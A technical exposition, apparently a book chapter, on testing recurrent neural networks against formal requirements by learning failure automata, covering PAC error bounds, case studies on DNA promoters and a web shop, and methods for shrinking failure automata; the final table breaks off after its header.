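### What an empty automaton means

If the returned automaton accepts nothing and has passed its test, then H is empty and every failure is missed. The guarantee becomes D(F) ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − δ, so the network probably fails on at most a fraction ε of the words drawn from D. The failure set F may still be large or even infinite.

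The proposition bounds the probability of drawing a failure. The abstract of the 2021 paper describes this as an upper bound on the probability that the failure set is nonempty, which is a different and stronger claim. A given network either has failures or does not, and the proof assigns no probability to that. The confidence 1 − δ applies to the procedure. If it were run on many networks whose failure rates exceed ε, at most a fraction δ of the runs would wrongly end with an empty automaton that had passed.

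An empty automaton that passed has faced only one random test, because once a failure is in the table, every later automaton accepts it. The bound can therefore be slightly tighter. The 2020 paper computes it from the number of words drawn, m, as (1/m) ln(1/δ), which gives 0.77% instead of 1% for a sample of 600 words with δ = 0.01.

#### Empty, but with a failed test

Even an empty automaton, one that accepts no words, can prove that the network fails. If the last test found words on which the automaton disagrees with the correct answer, each of those words is a failure, because the automaton rejected it and the correct answer was yes. Mayr and colleagues include this case in their main theorem.

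With a limit of more than one state, the 2021 algorithm would continue after such a test and add the failure to the table. The 2020 version also limits the length of queried words, so it can draw a long failure, hit the length limit while repairing the table, and return the old, empty automaton. Its pseudocode returns only the automaton, whereas the 2021 pseudocode also returns the test result and the counterexample. Someone who looked only at the empty diagram would report that the network had passed, even though the run had found a failure.

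#### Why certainty is out of reach

No algorithm can always tell whether a failure set is empty, so a better algorithm could not make every empty result certain. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether the network accepts any word. That problem is a special case of checking whether a failure set is empty, because if P is the empty set, the network must reject everything and the failure set is C itself.

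Bollig's proof uses probabilistic automata, which move from state to state at random with fixed probabilities for each symbol. Each word therefore has some probability of leaving the automaton in a final state. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether this probability reaches a given threshold for at least one word. He constructs a recurrent network that computes the probability. The network's vector holds the probability of being in each state, a matrix multiplication updates these numbers after each symbol, and the activation function sets the numbers to zero for states that the symbol cannot lead to. The last layer compares the resulting probability with the threshold. An algorithm that could decide whether any given network accepts at least one word would therefore also decide the question for probabilistic automata, so no such algorithm exists.

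Half of the problem remains solvable. If a failure exists, running the network on all words in order of length will eventually find it. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and at no point can anyone conclude that the failure set is empty. So the contrast between a certain "nonempty" and a merely probable "empty" is not a peculiarity of Bounded-L*. (The theorem applies to networks that calculate with exact numbers. On a real computer, a network has finitely many possible internal states, but 128 numbers of 32 bits each already allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them.)

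In the experiments of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, their method missed real failures. They generated 30 random automata over five symbols, trained a network on each, and checked the networks against 138 requirements with both ε and δ set to 0.0005. Plain random testing found a violation in 122 cases and their method found one in 109, so their method missed a real violation in at least 13 cases. An average run took 21 seconds and the limit was ten minutes, so few of these can have been time-outs, and most presumably ended with the verdict "property satisfied". This is compatible with the guarantee, which permits failures rarer than 1 in 2,000. The random tester ran the networks on about 286,000 words on average, ten times as many as their method, and so had a better chance of hitting rare failures.

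### The TATA-box study

The study of human DNA by Mayr and colleagues shows how much an empty result depends on D. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that controls whether a gene is active. Some promoters contain a TATA box, a short sequence rich in the letters T and A that indicates where the cell should start copying the gene. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to tell the two kinds of promoter apart, using 2,067 human promoters with a TATA box and 14,388 without, each 50 letters long. They trained until the network classified all of them correctly, and they set no sequences aside for testing.

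The requirement P was that T and A together outnumber C and G in the six positions from −30 to −25, counted from the point where copying starts. They checked C ⊆ P, meaning that the six letters meet this requirement whenever the network reports a TATA box. Every run returned an empty automaton.

| ε and δ | Random words in the test | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 8,295 | 66 |
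| 0.0001 | 105,967 | 868 |

The largest test contained more than six times as many sequences as the training data. According to the 2020 paper, its words were generated with length 50 over the alphabet {A, T, C, G}. The paper mentions no other adjustment, so the letters were presumably uniform and independent. In that case, 42 of every 64 words violate the condition on average, because only 22 of the 64 patterns of A/T and C/G in six positions have at least four A/T. The network would then have correctly rejected all of the roughly 69,500 forbidden words.

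Real promoters differ from random letters, so this result is less impressive than it would be if the network read only random letters. *On the Role of TATA Boxes and TATA-Binding Protein in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2023) reports that in mammals, C and G outnumber A and T everywhere in the promoter except between positions −30 and −26, where the two are almost equal. Uniform letters therefore resemble real DNA fairly well, on average, in the six positions that the requirement concerns, but poorly in the other 44.

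Those 44 letters matter because they are also part of the network's input. *DNA structural features of eukaryotic TATA‐containing and TATA‐less promoters* (2017) reports that, in humans and mice, promoters with a TATA box contain considerably less C and G in the 500 letters before the starting point. A network could learn to use this difference as a shortcut. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly reports a TATA box whenever at least 36 of the other 44 letters are A or T. This failure would occur on about 8 in a million uniformly random words, and even the largest test would miss it about 41% of the time. It could be far more common in real DNA, where neighbouring letters are not independent.

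A better D would start from real sequences. *Structural Features of DNA in TATA-Containing and TATA-Less Core Promoters* (2026) gives the letter frequencies at each position in human promoters from −50 to +30, so one could draw each letter using those frequencies, although this would still ignore the dependence between neighbours. One could also take real promoters and alter the letters in the box. Oubounyt, Louadi and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *DeePromoter* when they trained a network to recognise promoters. They made their negative examples from promoter sequences rather than other parts of the genome, to give the network a harder task.

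The requirement is also much looser than the biological definition. *Frequency distribution of TATA Box and extension sequences on human promoters* (2006) gives the typical TATA box as TATAWAWN, where W means A or T and N means any letter. A random eight-letter sequence has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching this pattern, whereas about a third of all six-letter sequences satisfy the requirement, including AAAAAA. The network could therefore satisfy P and still report a TATA box in many sequences that have none.

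The test also did not check whether the network recognises TATA boxes when they are present. The 2020 paper concludes that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property, but a network that rejects every sequence would also satisfy C ⊆ P. This network probably accepted a fair number of words, since the attempts to learn an automaton for C itself all timed out, and they would have ended quickly if the network had rejected everything. However, the published results do not give its recall on new sequences. The 2021 paper draws the more careful conclusion that the network satisfies the requirement with PAC guarantees.

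### When the last test finds disagreements

For an automaton that has failed its last test, Mayr and colleagues derive their weaker error bound as follows. Let r be the number of words in the last test, k the number of disagreements, and η the true probability that automaton and failure set disagree on a word drawn from D. The probability of exactly k disagreements is

(r choose k) · ηᵏ · (1 − η)ʳ⁻ᵏ.

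Since ηᵏ is at most 1 and 1 − η is less than e^(−η), this is less than (r choose k) · e^(−η(r−k)). As in the original argument, the test in round i may contribute a risk of at most δ/2ⁱ. The sample size was chosen so that rε = i ln 2 − ln δ, apart from rounding. Setting the expression equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for η gives the new bound:

(rε + ln (r choose k)) / (r − k).

For k = 0 this equals ε. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first test has 530 words, and a single disagreement gives (5.3 + 6.3)/529, or about 0.022. The theorem uses the largest value over all rounds, which here comes from the first round because its sample is the smallest.

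The bound grows quickly with k. The last column of the table gives a standard alternative, a one-sided confidence limit calculated from the probability of *at most* k disagreements.

| Disagreements among 530 words | Observed share | Bound of Mayr and colleagues | One-sided binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

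Much of the difference comes from replacing ηᵏ with 1. If η is around 0.02, this makes the estimated probability 50 times too large for k = 1 and 2,500 times too large for k = 2.

The derivation also has a gap. It bounds the probability of one particular number of disagreements, k, as if k were fixed before the test, but k is a result of the test. Covering every possible k requires a further union bound, which divides the permitted risk δ among the values of k, for example by giving k disagreements a share of δ/2ᵏ⁺¹. This raises the bound for one disagreement only slightly, from 2.2% to about 2.4%. The binomial limit does not need this correction. Because the limit rises with k, it can be too low only if k is at or below a certain number, and the probability of that is already within the permitted risk.

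A weaker error bound also weakens the bounds on precision and recall. If an automaton accepts 2% of the words drawn from D and ε = 0.01, up to half of the accepted words could be false alarms. After one disagreement, the error bound rises from 0.01 to 0.022. This is more than the 2% that the automaton accepts, so every accepted word could be a false alarm. In the study of round and square brackets, Mayr and colleagues report an average bound of 0.009 for the runs with ε = 0.0005, eighteen times the requested value.

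Even with disagreements, it remains certain that failures exist. If the automaton rejected the word in a disagreement, the word is a real failure and can serve as another witness. If the automaton accepted it, the word is a false alarm, which disproves the claim that every accepted word is a failure.

### What the certificate depends on

The proof assumes that the network gives the same answer each time it reads the same word. Mayr and colleagues note that both the network and the requirement are deterministic in their setting, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe their own approach as noise-free. Real systems can break this assumption. A network's output may be partly random by design, or an engineer may forget to turn off dropout, which randomly deactivates units during training. Rounding can also differ between machines, which can change the answer when a score is close to the cut-off.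 A 1 in the table then means only that the network failed on this word once. Running each witness several times will usually reveal the problem. If the answers vary, one can claim only that the network sometimes fails on that word.

The certificate also applies to only one version of the network. Further training or a different cut-off changes C, so an old witness may no longer be a failure. Rerunning the stored witnesses after every change takes little compute, but a new network that passes on all of them may have new failures.

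An error in the requirement is harder to notice. The table records disagreements with P, so if P is wrong, some of the "failures" may be words on which the network is right. P must also give a sensible answer for every word that the algorithm might query, including words that never occur as real inputs. Bounded-L* always starts with the empty word and the one-symbol words, even if every real input has 50 letters. A program that counts letters in six positions finds none in the empty word, so T and A do not outnumber C and G, and the program classifies the empty word as forbidden. If the network accepted it, the algorithm would report a failure that doesn't matter to biologists. Before anyone reports a violation, someone who knows the application should therefore check that a few of the witnesses could occur as real inputs and that the network misclassifies them.

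Finally, the proof requires every accepting state to be backed by a word that somebody has run on the network. The observation table meets this condition, but some other ways of obtaining an automaton don't. Subtracting the requirement from a learned model of the network creates accepting states that no query has confirmed, which is how the false failures of the cruise controller arose. A learner that assumes every extension of an error is also an error may record positive answers without running the network, and these are only as reliable as the assumption. Replacing the learned automaton with a smaller separating automaton, which only has to be correct on two chosen sets of words, can also lose the proof. In all these cases, running the network on an accepted word and finding a real failure restores the proof that failures exist.

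## Reading the states, paths and loops

The learner outputs a failure automaton as a list of transitions, which a person then has to turn into a sentence about the network, such as "it accepts words with two b's in a row if they end in a". In the running example we already know this sentence, because we defined the failures by it. The procedure below recovers it from the transitions alone.

### A reading procedure

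#### Remove what adds nothing

It helps to start with the smallest DFA for the language. Two states are redundant if the same continuations lead to acceptance from both, and standard algorithms merge such states. Bounded-L* never produces a redundant pair, because each of its states has a different row in the observation table. Minimising therefore matters only for automata from other sources, such as one obtained by subtracting the requirement from a model of the network.

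A minimal DFA has at most one dead state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. The diagram can omit this state and all arrows into it, so that a missing arrow means the word is rejected whatever follows. With a large alphabet, this can remove most of the arrows. In the running example, adding bba to the end of any word produces a failure, so there is no dead state and no beginning of a word rules out a later failure.

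#### Find the shortest path to each accepting state

A breadth-first search tries all paths of one symbol from the start state, then all paths of two symbols, and so on. It finds a shortest word for each accepting state. In a DFA with k states, this word has at most k − 1 symbols, because a longer path would visit some state twice, and removing the part between the two visits would give a shorter word. In the running example, the only accepting state is q3 and the word is bba.

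The observation table contains a witness for every accepting state, but the shortest path to that state may spell a different, untested word, so it is best to run the network on that word before reading further. A single fault can require several accepting states, because the automaton separates states from which different continuations lead to failure.

#### Say what each state remembers

The current state is the DFA's only memory, so each state represents what still matters about the word so far. One can describe a state by collecting a few short words that lead to it and the shortest continuation from it to a failure.

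| State | Short words that lead there | Shortest continuation to a failure | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | λ, a, ba | bba | no "bb"; empty or ends in a |
| q1 | b, ab, bab | ba | no "bb"; ends in b |
| q2 | bb, abb, bbb | a | contains "bb"; ends in b |
| q3 | bba, bbaa, bbba | λ | contains "bb"; ends in a |

A guessed description can easily fit the listed words but not all the others. One can check the descriptions without running the network. The empty word must fit the description of the start state. For each arrow, if a word fits the description of the state where the arrow begins, then the same word with the arrow's symbol added at the end must fit the description of the state where the arrow ends. If these conditions hold, every word fits the description of the state it reaches, by induction on the word's length.

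"The last three symbols are bba" is not a correct description of q3, because the arrow from q3 to itself keeps bbaa in q3, and bbaa ends in baa. The four descriptions in the table are exact because they hold for all eight arrows and no word fits two of them.

#### Follow the loops

Without the dead state, every loop in the diagram lies on some path from the start to an accepting state. A word that follows this path can go round the loop any number of times and still be accepted, so each loop stands for an infinite family of words. A diagram without loops accepts only finitely many words. The running example has five loops that pass through no state twice. In the table, xⁿ means x repeated n times.

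| Loop | Symbols on the loop | A family of failures |
|---|---|---|
| q0 → q0 | a | aⁿbba |
| q0 → q1 → q0 | ba | (ba)ⁿbba |
| q2 → q2 | b | bbbⁿa |
| q2 → q3 → q2 | ab | bb(ab)ⁿa |
| q3 → q3 | a | bbaaⁿ |

No path leads back from q2 or q3 to the first two states, so every failure crosses the arrow from q1 to q2 exactly once, when two b's first occur in a row. An arrow that every accepting path crosses marks something all the failures have in common, while the loops show what can vary.

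The families are predictions, since only the words with a 1 in the table are certain failures. A loop should therefore be tested on the network with several values of n, including large ones.

#### Compare with the requirement

The smallest DFA for "not P" accepts the words that contain "bb" and has three states. Words without "bb" lead to p1 if they end in b and to p0 otherwise, and words with "bb" lead to p2. When this DFA and the failure automaton read the same words, q0 occurs with p0, q1 with p1, and both q2 and q3 with p2.

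The requirement therefore explains everything except the difference between q2 and q3, which must come from the network. Words that reach either state break the requirement, and their last symbol determines which of the two they reach. So among the forbidden words, the network accepts those that end in a. One can also make the automaton smaller by removing the part that comes from the requirement. If P is not regular, as with matching brackets, no DFA for "not P" exists, and one can only compare individual words.

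The failure automaton contains no information about how the network classifies words that P allows. The network in the example accepts all of them. If it rejected them all, C ∖ P would be the same set and the automaton would have the same four states. The diagram therefore doesn't show whether the last symbol also affects the network's answer on these words.

### A web shop with planted faults

In the web-shop study, Mayr and colleagues planted the failures by changing the model of the shop so that it also permitted sequences that broke their two requirements. They used the changed model to label 100,000 random sequences of up to 16 actions, then deliberately overfitted the network so that it would accept the faulty sequences. The network made no mistakes on 16,000 test sequences. If the changed model also labelled these, the perfect score only means that the network had learned the planted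 faults along with everything else.

In the failure automaton for the empty-cart requirement, Mayr and colleagues point out a path where the customer opens a session, lists the available products, and buys with an empty cart. The network classifies this sequence as correct.

This requirement depends only on the cart, so a sequence with just one purchase breaks it. A DFA for "not P" doesn't need the other two actions. If every accepting path in the failure automaton includes them, that must be because the network rejects an empty-cart purchase without them.

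Mayr and colleagues concluded from the diagram that the requirement was violated every time the customer listed products in an open session. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a customer who lists the products and then leaves, or adds one to the cart and buys it, has broken no rule. The pattern makes more sense if it means that the network accepts purchases from an empty cart once the customer has listed products in an open session. One could test this on sequences in which the customer lists the products several times, or fills the cart and empties it before buying.

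Whether the listing is necessary is a separate claim. To check it, one would leave the listing out and see whether the network rejects a customer who opens a session and buys immediately. One should also look at correct purchases. If the shop's model requires customers to list products before any purchase, then the listing is a normal part of buying and does not distinguish the faulty sequences. (Even a pattern that passes these tests would leave the cause open, although here the planted training data are the obvious candidate.)

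In the failure automaton for the double click, one path consists of opening a session, listing products, and buying twice. Mayr and colleagues noticed that this automaton also shows violations of the empty-cart requirement, because a path can reach the state before the second click without adding a product. Every witness is a word that the network accepts, so each one is worth checking against all the other requirements too.

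The table gives the mean times in seconds.

| Requirement | ε | First witness | Complete automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase with an empty cart | 0.01 | 3.9 | 175 |
| No purchase with an empty cart | 0.001 | 0.7 | 103 |
| No purchase with an empty cart | 0.0001 | 2.6 | 191 |
| No double click | 0.01 | 81 | 148 |
| No double click | 0.001 | 37 | 428 |
| No double click | 0.0001 | 42 | 250 |

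The first witness appeared after about 1–2% of the total time for the empty cart and after 9% to 55% for the double click. The fastest double-click run at ε = 0.01 finished in 0.002 seconds, about as quickly as the cruise-controller runs that found nothing. That run probably returned an empty automaton and missed the planted fault, although the paper states that the method correctly found that both requirements were violated.

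Mayr and colleagues knew what they had planted, so they could have measured how much of it the automata covered and how many false alarms the automata added. They report only that every automaton passed its last test, which bounds the total error but does not show how much of it comes from missed failures and how much from false alarms.

### Two networks that disagree

The disagreement automaton for two networks, one trained on Tomita's fifth grammar and the other on part of it, has to be read slightly differently. The grammar is usually defined as the set of words with an even number of each of two symbols. Both networks have the same design, with 42,296 weights. Mayr and colleagues trained the first on 5,000 sequences labeled according to the whole grammar, and the second on a million sequences labeled according to the part.

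If a word leads to an accepting state in this automaton, exactly one of the two networks accepts it, but the diagram does not show which. The reader can find out by running both networks on the word, or by learning two automata, one for words that only the first network accepts and one for words that only the second accepts.

The comparison with the requirement also changes, because the two networks should disagree on every word that is in the grammar but not in the smaller language. Even if both had learned their training languages perfectly, the automaton would not have been empty. Its differences from a DFA for these expected disagreements are the interesting part.

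The second network rejects the empty word, which belongs to the grammar because it contains zero of each symbol and zero is even. This disagreement is especially easy to read from the automaton, which accepts the empty word exactly when its start state is accepting. It is also certain, because the learner always queries the empty word when it sets up the table. The second network was trained on the smaller language, so its rejection is a mistake only if that language contains the empty word.

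If the empty word had been the only disagreement, the smallest DFA would have had two states, and hiding the dead one would have left a single accepting state with no arrows.

### Checking while learning

In the web shop, learning the complete automaton for the empty cart took between 45 and 138 times as long as finding the first witness. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, stop at the first witness and then try to extend it to a family of failures. Their algorithm learns the network's own language C and checks every automaton the learner proposes:

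1. L* proposes an automaton H for C.
2. An exact algorithm for finite automata searches for a word that H accepts and P forbids. For this, P has to be a DFA.
3. If there is such a word, the algorithm runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word, the algorithm reports a failure and stops. Otherwise H is wrong about the word, and L* uses it as a counterexample to improve H.
4. If there is no such word, the algorithm tests on random words whether the network accepts anything that H rejects. If it finds such a word, L* uses it to improve H. If not, the verdict is "property satisfied".

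The random test only has to look for words that the network accepts and H rejects. H may accept words that the network rejects, because if H contains all of C and lies inside P, then C also lies inside P.

In the running example, the algorithm can find a failure without drawing any random words. The network accepts λ, a and b, so the first automaton has one state and accepts everything. The shortest forbidden word this automaton accepts is bb, which the network rejects. With bb as a counterexample, L* builds an automaton with three states, for λ, b and bb. The shortest forbidden word the new automaton accepts is bba. The network accepts bba too, so the algorithm reports bba as a failure, after running the network on 11 words.

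Bounded-L*'s table contained nothing useful until a random failure turned up. Here the requirement itself guides the choice of words to try. However, the three-state automaton does not describe the network well. It reaches the same state after bba as after b, so it accepts bbaab, which the network rejects. Stopping early leaves such mistakes in place, so it would be wrong to read this automaton as a finished failure automaton.

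#### Repeating a loop

In one experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues found the counterexample abcee and saw that abce forms a loop in the learned automaton. They ran the network on (abce)ⁿe for every n from 1 to 100. The network accepted all 100 words, and all of them broke the requirement. They call a family of counterexamples like this a "faulty flow".

To automate the search, they combine H with the DFA for the requirement into a machine that tracks the states of both. They then split the counterexample into a beginning and an end at every point. If the combined machine has a loop at the split, they insert the loop n times between the two parts. The loop returns both automata to the states they were in, so H accepts the longer word and P forbids it, just like the original. All that remains is to check whether the network accepts it. A loop in H alone would not be enough, because repeating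 it could turn a forbidden word into a legal one.

For the counterexample bba and the three-state automaton above, four of these tests give the following results.

| Beginning | Inserted loop | Words | Does the network accept them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | a | aⁿbba | always |
| bb | b | bbbⁿa | always |
| bba | ba | bba(ba)ⁿ | always |
| bba | ab | bba(ab)ⁿ | never |

According to the automaton, the network should accept all four families. The automaton is wrong about the last one, and running the network shows this immediately. A loop can therefore be useful even in a rough automaton, if someone tests it.

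Khmelnitsky and colleagues report a faulty flow if more than 20 of the 100 words are failures. They found one for 81 of 109 counterexamples. The threshold is low, since it allows the network to be right on 79 of the 100 words. If a network makes the mistake of the running example only on words of up to 30 symbols, the family bbbⁿa contains failures up to n = 27 and none after that, but it still counts as a faulty flow. Reporting the values of n at which the network fails would show whether the failures continue, stop at some length, or occur only for, say, even n.

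The 81 successes also have no baseline for comparison. The search can try many loops for each counterexample and needs only one to succeed. To measure how much the loops contribute, one could insert random strings of the same length that keep the word forbidden, and count how often the network accepts the result.

#### Comparison with the alternatives

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their method with plain random sampling and with extracting a complete automaton from the network before checking it. They used the 30 networks and 138 requirements described earlier. They made each requirement by taking the automaton used to produce a network's training data and making more of its states accepting, so the requirement allowed everything the network should accept and usually more.

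| Method | Violations found | Mean time in seconds | Mean length of counterexample | Mean number of membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extracting, then checking | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extraction produced automata with 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, and needed about 130 times as many queries. Its mean time was 444 seconds with a limit of 600, so many runs probably timed out before they produced anything to check.

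The comparison with random sampling is less clear. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe their method as 4.5 times faster, but the sampler had a much stricter stopping rule. By the formula in their pseudocode, it had to draw about 16.6 million words before a requirement counted as satisfied. The first random test in the property-directed method needed only about 16,600, because it used Angluin's formula. At the sampler's average speed of about 3,100 words per second, 16.6 million words would take about an hour and a half, so the 16 runs that found no violation must have reached the ten-minute limit. Those runs account for about 70 seconds of the sampler's 92-second average. In the 122 runs that found a violation, sampling took only about 25 seconds on average.

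The difference in length is more convincing. Random sampling returns whatever failures it draws, and these are often long if the distribution produces many long words. The property-directed method takes its candidates from a small automaton H. If H has k states and the requirement P has m, the shortest word that H accepts and P forbids has fewer than k × m symbols.

The results also depend on how the random test in step 4 chooses its words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried three methods, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. Choosing symbols uniformly at random led to 94 violations in an average of 89 seconds. Using the current automaton to draw both words it accepts and words it rejects led to 109 in 38 seconds. Searching for words with scores close to the network's cut-off led to only 30 and took 177 seconds. The second method worked best, but it changes the sampling distribution, so ε then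 bounds the error on words that the current automaton helped to select.

A further experiment used records of who met whom in places such as schools and hospitals. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of infection, in which each person meets the next and each meeting is later than the one before. The requirement was only that any two neighbours in the chain had met, regardless of when. For all seven networks, the property-directed method found a counterexample of length two, a pair of people who never met.

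Random sampling found counterexamples averaging 13.1 in length, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues consider much less informative. But one counterexample of 71 people raised this average, and the other six had between two and seven. The running times were also similar, at 0.41 seconds for the property-directed method and 0.48 for sampling, while extraction took 656 seconds. Khmelnitsky and colleagues add that the short counterexamples revealed both wrong contacts and overlooked ones. A check of C ⊆ P can reveal only the wrong ones, because an overlooked contact makes the network reject a chain it should accept.

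The automata from the property-directed runs averaged two states, too few to record who met whom in a school. Almost everything a person can learn about these networks from the runs is in the pairs.

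## Making the automaton smaller and easier to read

A failure automaton can be exactly right and still hide a simple pattern. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that crashes whenever a customer adds a certain product to the cart twice and then removes it. A DFA that only checks for two additions followed by a removal needs four states. But the shop has other rules, such as that a customer must open a session and log in before using the cart. Every sequence that crashes the shop obeys these rules, so a DFA that accepts exactly those sequences must check them too. This DFA has 20 states, according to *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026). The developers already know how sessions and logins work, and the states that track them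 make the double addition hard to see.

Rules about valid inputs can also make a network's automaton larger. In the study of human DNA, every real input has 50 letters. Suppose the failures were the 50-letter words that contain TATA. A DFA for this set needs at least 51 states to count the letters, but five states are enough to detect TATA in words of any length.

### Choosing the symbols

One remedy is to give the learner fewer, more meaningful symbols. In the work on program errors that Chapman, Chockler and colleagues began in 2015, the user marks events in a program's source code, such as a call to a certain function. Each event is a letter, so every run of the program produces a word. The learned DFA describes which sequences of events can end in a failed assertion and leaves out everything the program does between those events.

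Chockler and colleagues answer the membership queries with a bounded model checker, a tool that examines all runs of a program up to a chosen number of loop iterations. The user can also limit the length of the words. If a word comes from a real run within both limits, the automaton accepts it exactly when some run within those limits with the same events violates the assertion. This guarantee does not cover longer runs.

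Their example is a short program that calls a function g with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, then calls a function f, where the assertion fails. The number of calls to g depends on the input, but g ends the program if it receives a number above 100. With both bounds set to 4, the learned automaton has a loop for g, followed by f and the failure. It therefore accepts a word made of 120 g's, one f and the letter that marks the failed assertion. No real run produces this word, because the program ends during the 102nd call of g. If g could not end the program, the same automaton would be exactly right for runs of every length, even though the tool had examined only short ones.

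The tool can also choose the bounds itself by raising them until the automaton stops changing and no arrow leaves an accepting state. A failed assertion ends the program, so an arrow out of an accepting state means the bounds are too low. The tool can stop too early under this rule. In the example, the automaton with the g loop would stay the same until the bounds passed 100, and the tool would have stopped long before then.

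Choosing useful events requires some idea of where the problem lies. Chockler and colleagues tried their tool on JQ, a program of over 75,000 lines for processing JSON data. JQ could not find a module if the user wrote its folder as "./mod" instead of "mod". They first used an ordinary debugger to find the function responsible, suspected its three arguments, and defined events that tracked them. The automaton then showed which events led to the error, and they used it to write a fix. The bug came from JQ's public bug tracker, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text describes it as previously unknown.

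For a network, the events have to be features of the input. In the DNA study, one could use one symbol for both A and T and another for both C and G, because the requirement doesn't distinguish within these pairs, though the network might. A word of 50 new symbols then stands for 2⁵⁰ real sequences, only some of which may be failures. Chockler and colleagues count a word as a failure if at least one run behind it fails, and their model checker can search all the runs within the bounds. With a black-box network, one can only test a sample of the sequences. Any failure found this way is certain, but a word with no failures in the sample may still stand for a sequence that fails.

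### Leaving some words free

Chockler and colleagues suggest that their automata could shrink further if it did not matter how they classify words that no run produces. Yaacov and colleagues implement this idea. The user supplies a test space T, a language of sequences worth testing. Each word in T passes, fails, or is invalid because the system cannot execute it. Let S be the set of words in T that the system can execute, and B the set of words in S that fail.

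A *failure explanation* is a language that contains every word in B and no word in S ∖ B. A DFA for a failure explanation is therefore a separating automaton, which must accept one set of words and reject another but may do either with the rest. The four-state DFA for the shop recognizes a failure explanation, since it accepts every sequence in B and none that the shop handles correctly, though it also accepts many that no customer could carry out. The smallest DFA for a failure explanation never has more states than the smallest DFA for B, because B is itself a failure explanation.

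The definition allows bad explanations. For the same bug, Yaacov and colleagues mention an automaton that also requires more logins than logouts. This condition is irrelevant to the bug, but the automaton still classifies every test correctly. They therefore look for the smallest automaton, assuming that irrelevant conditions add states.

Two variants deal with failures that appear long after their cause. Suppose the shop makes a mistake when a customer removes a product, but the wrong message appears only at checkout. A test that stops before checkout passes, so a failure explanation has to reject it, which draws attention to the checkout instead of the removal. An *eventual failure explanation* may accept a passing test if a failure has become unavoidable. Yaacov and colleagues call a failure avoidable if the test can still end in a pass, or can go on forever and pass again and again. In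 the shop example, the automaton may accept as soon as the customer removes the product.

*Early detection* also covers beginnings of tests that are not valid tests themselves. The automaton must accept such a beginning if at least one of its continuations is a failing test and none is a passing test. For example, if adding a product, logging out and logging in again always leads to an error, the automaton can accept at the logout. Early detection gives the learner less freedom, whereas an eventual failure explanation gives it more, so early detection can make the smallest automaton larger. Yaacov and colleagues prove this with an example over the alphabet {0, 1}, where the minimum rises from three states to four. With larger alphabets, the difference can be arbitrarily large.

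### From three labels to two

The algorithm of Yaacov and colleagues has three steps.

1. A version of L* learns a DFA whose states have one of three labels: accept, reject or "don't care". If a word is outside T, the answer to its membership query is "don't care", and the system does not have to run it. The equivalence test looks for mistakes under each label separately, because failures are usually rare and a single random search would seldom reach them.
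2. The algorithm changes some labels if the user wants one of the variants. For an eventual failure explanation, a rejecting state becomes "don't care" if failure is unavoidable from there. For early detection, a "don't care" state becomes accepting if some path from it leads to an accepting state and none leads to a rejecting state.
3. The algorithm draws sample words that lead to accepting or rejecting states and passes them to RPNI, an older method for learning a DFA from labelled examples. RPNI starts with a tree of all the sample words and merges states as long as every sample word keeps its correct label. Free words are not in the sample, so they never prevent a merge.

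The second and third steps took at most five seconds per system in the experiments. RPNI is fast because it never reconsiders a merge, but it may therefore miss the smallest automaton. Yaacov and colleagues tried a constraint solver for the last step, but it was much slower and gave no better results.

The learner spends most of its time building the three-valued automaton, which it needs before it can produce an automaton smaller than the exact failure automaton, the DFA for B. In the first experiment below, the three-valued automaton had between 10 and 75 states and was larger than the DFA for B on every system.

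### Twenty-seven industrial systems

Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on control software for lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips. The programs came from a public verification challenge in 2019. From each of 27 systems, they chose one error with a known failing sequence of 5 to 15 symbols. If a system had more than 25 symbols, they removed some that seemed irrelevant to the error, so part of the simplification came from using fewer symbols.

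The experiments used three setups. The first allowed every sequence the system can execute. The second allowed only tests that contain all the symbols of the known failing sequence. The third delayed each error until after three further "assert" steps. The table gives the smallest and largest number of states.

| Setup | Systems completed | Exact set B | Failure explanation | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
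| Unrestricted | 27 | 7–37 | 2–9 | – |
| All symbols of the known failure | 24 | 7–20 | 1–25 | 1–8 (early detection) |
| Delayed error | 26 | 10–32 | 5–11 | 2–8 (eventual failure) |

In the unrestricted setup, the median size fell from 11 states to 4, and 18 of the 27 explanations had 4 states. The largest exact automaton shrank from 37 states to 4. A four-state diagram fits easily on a page, but Yaacov and colleagues measured only size and did not ask anyone to read the diagrams.

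Early detection brought no consistent gain. Among the 24 systems that finished, it made the automaton smaller in six cases and larger in two, and left the size unchanged in 16. Two other systems exceeded the ten-hour time limit, and one ran out of memory.

This setup also shows two ways the method can go wrong. For one system, RPNI produced a failure explanation with 25 states, although the DFA for B had only nine and the smallest explanation can't have more states than that. For three other systems, the explanation had a single state and accepted everything. The test space was so narrow that it contained only failing tests, so "everything fails" was correct but gave a developer no information about the bug.

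With delayed errors, the eventual failure explanation had exactly three fewer states than the ordinary one in 18 of 26 cases. Yaacov and colleagues had built in a three-step delay, so this result mostly confirms that the relabelling works. They add that an engineer could probably cope with the three extra states. One system again exceeded the time limit.

### Two states for the running example

For a network, the free words can be those that the requirement P allows, because none of them can be a failure. The automaton then only has to separate the forbidden words that the network accepts from those it rejects. In the running example, these two groups differ in their last symbol, so two states are enough.

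| State | The word so far | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
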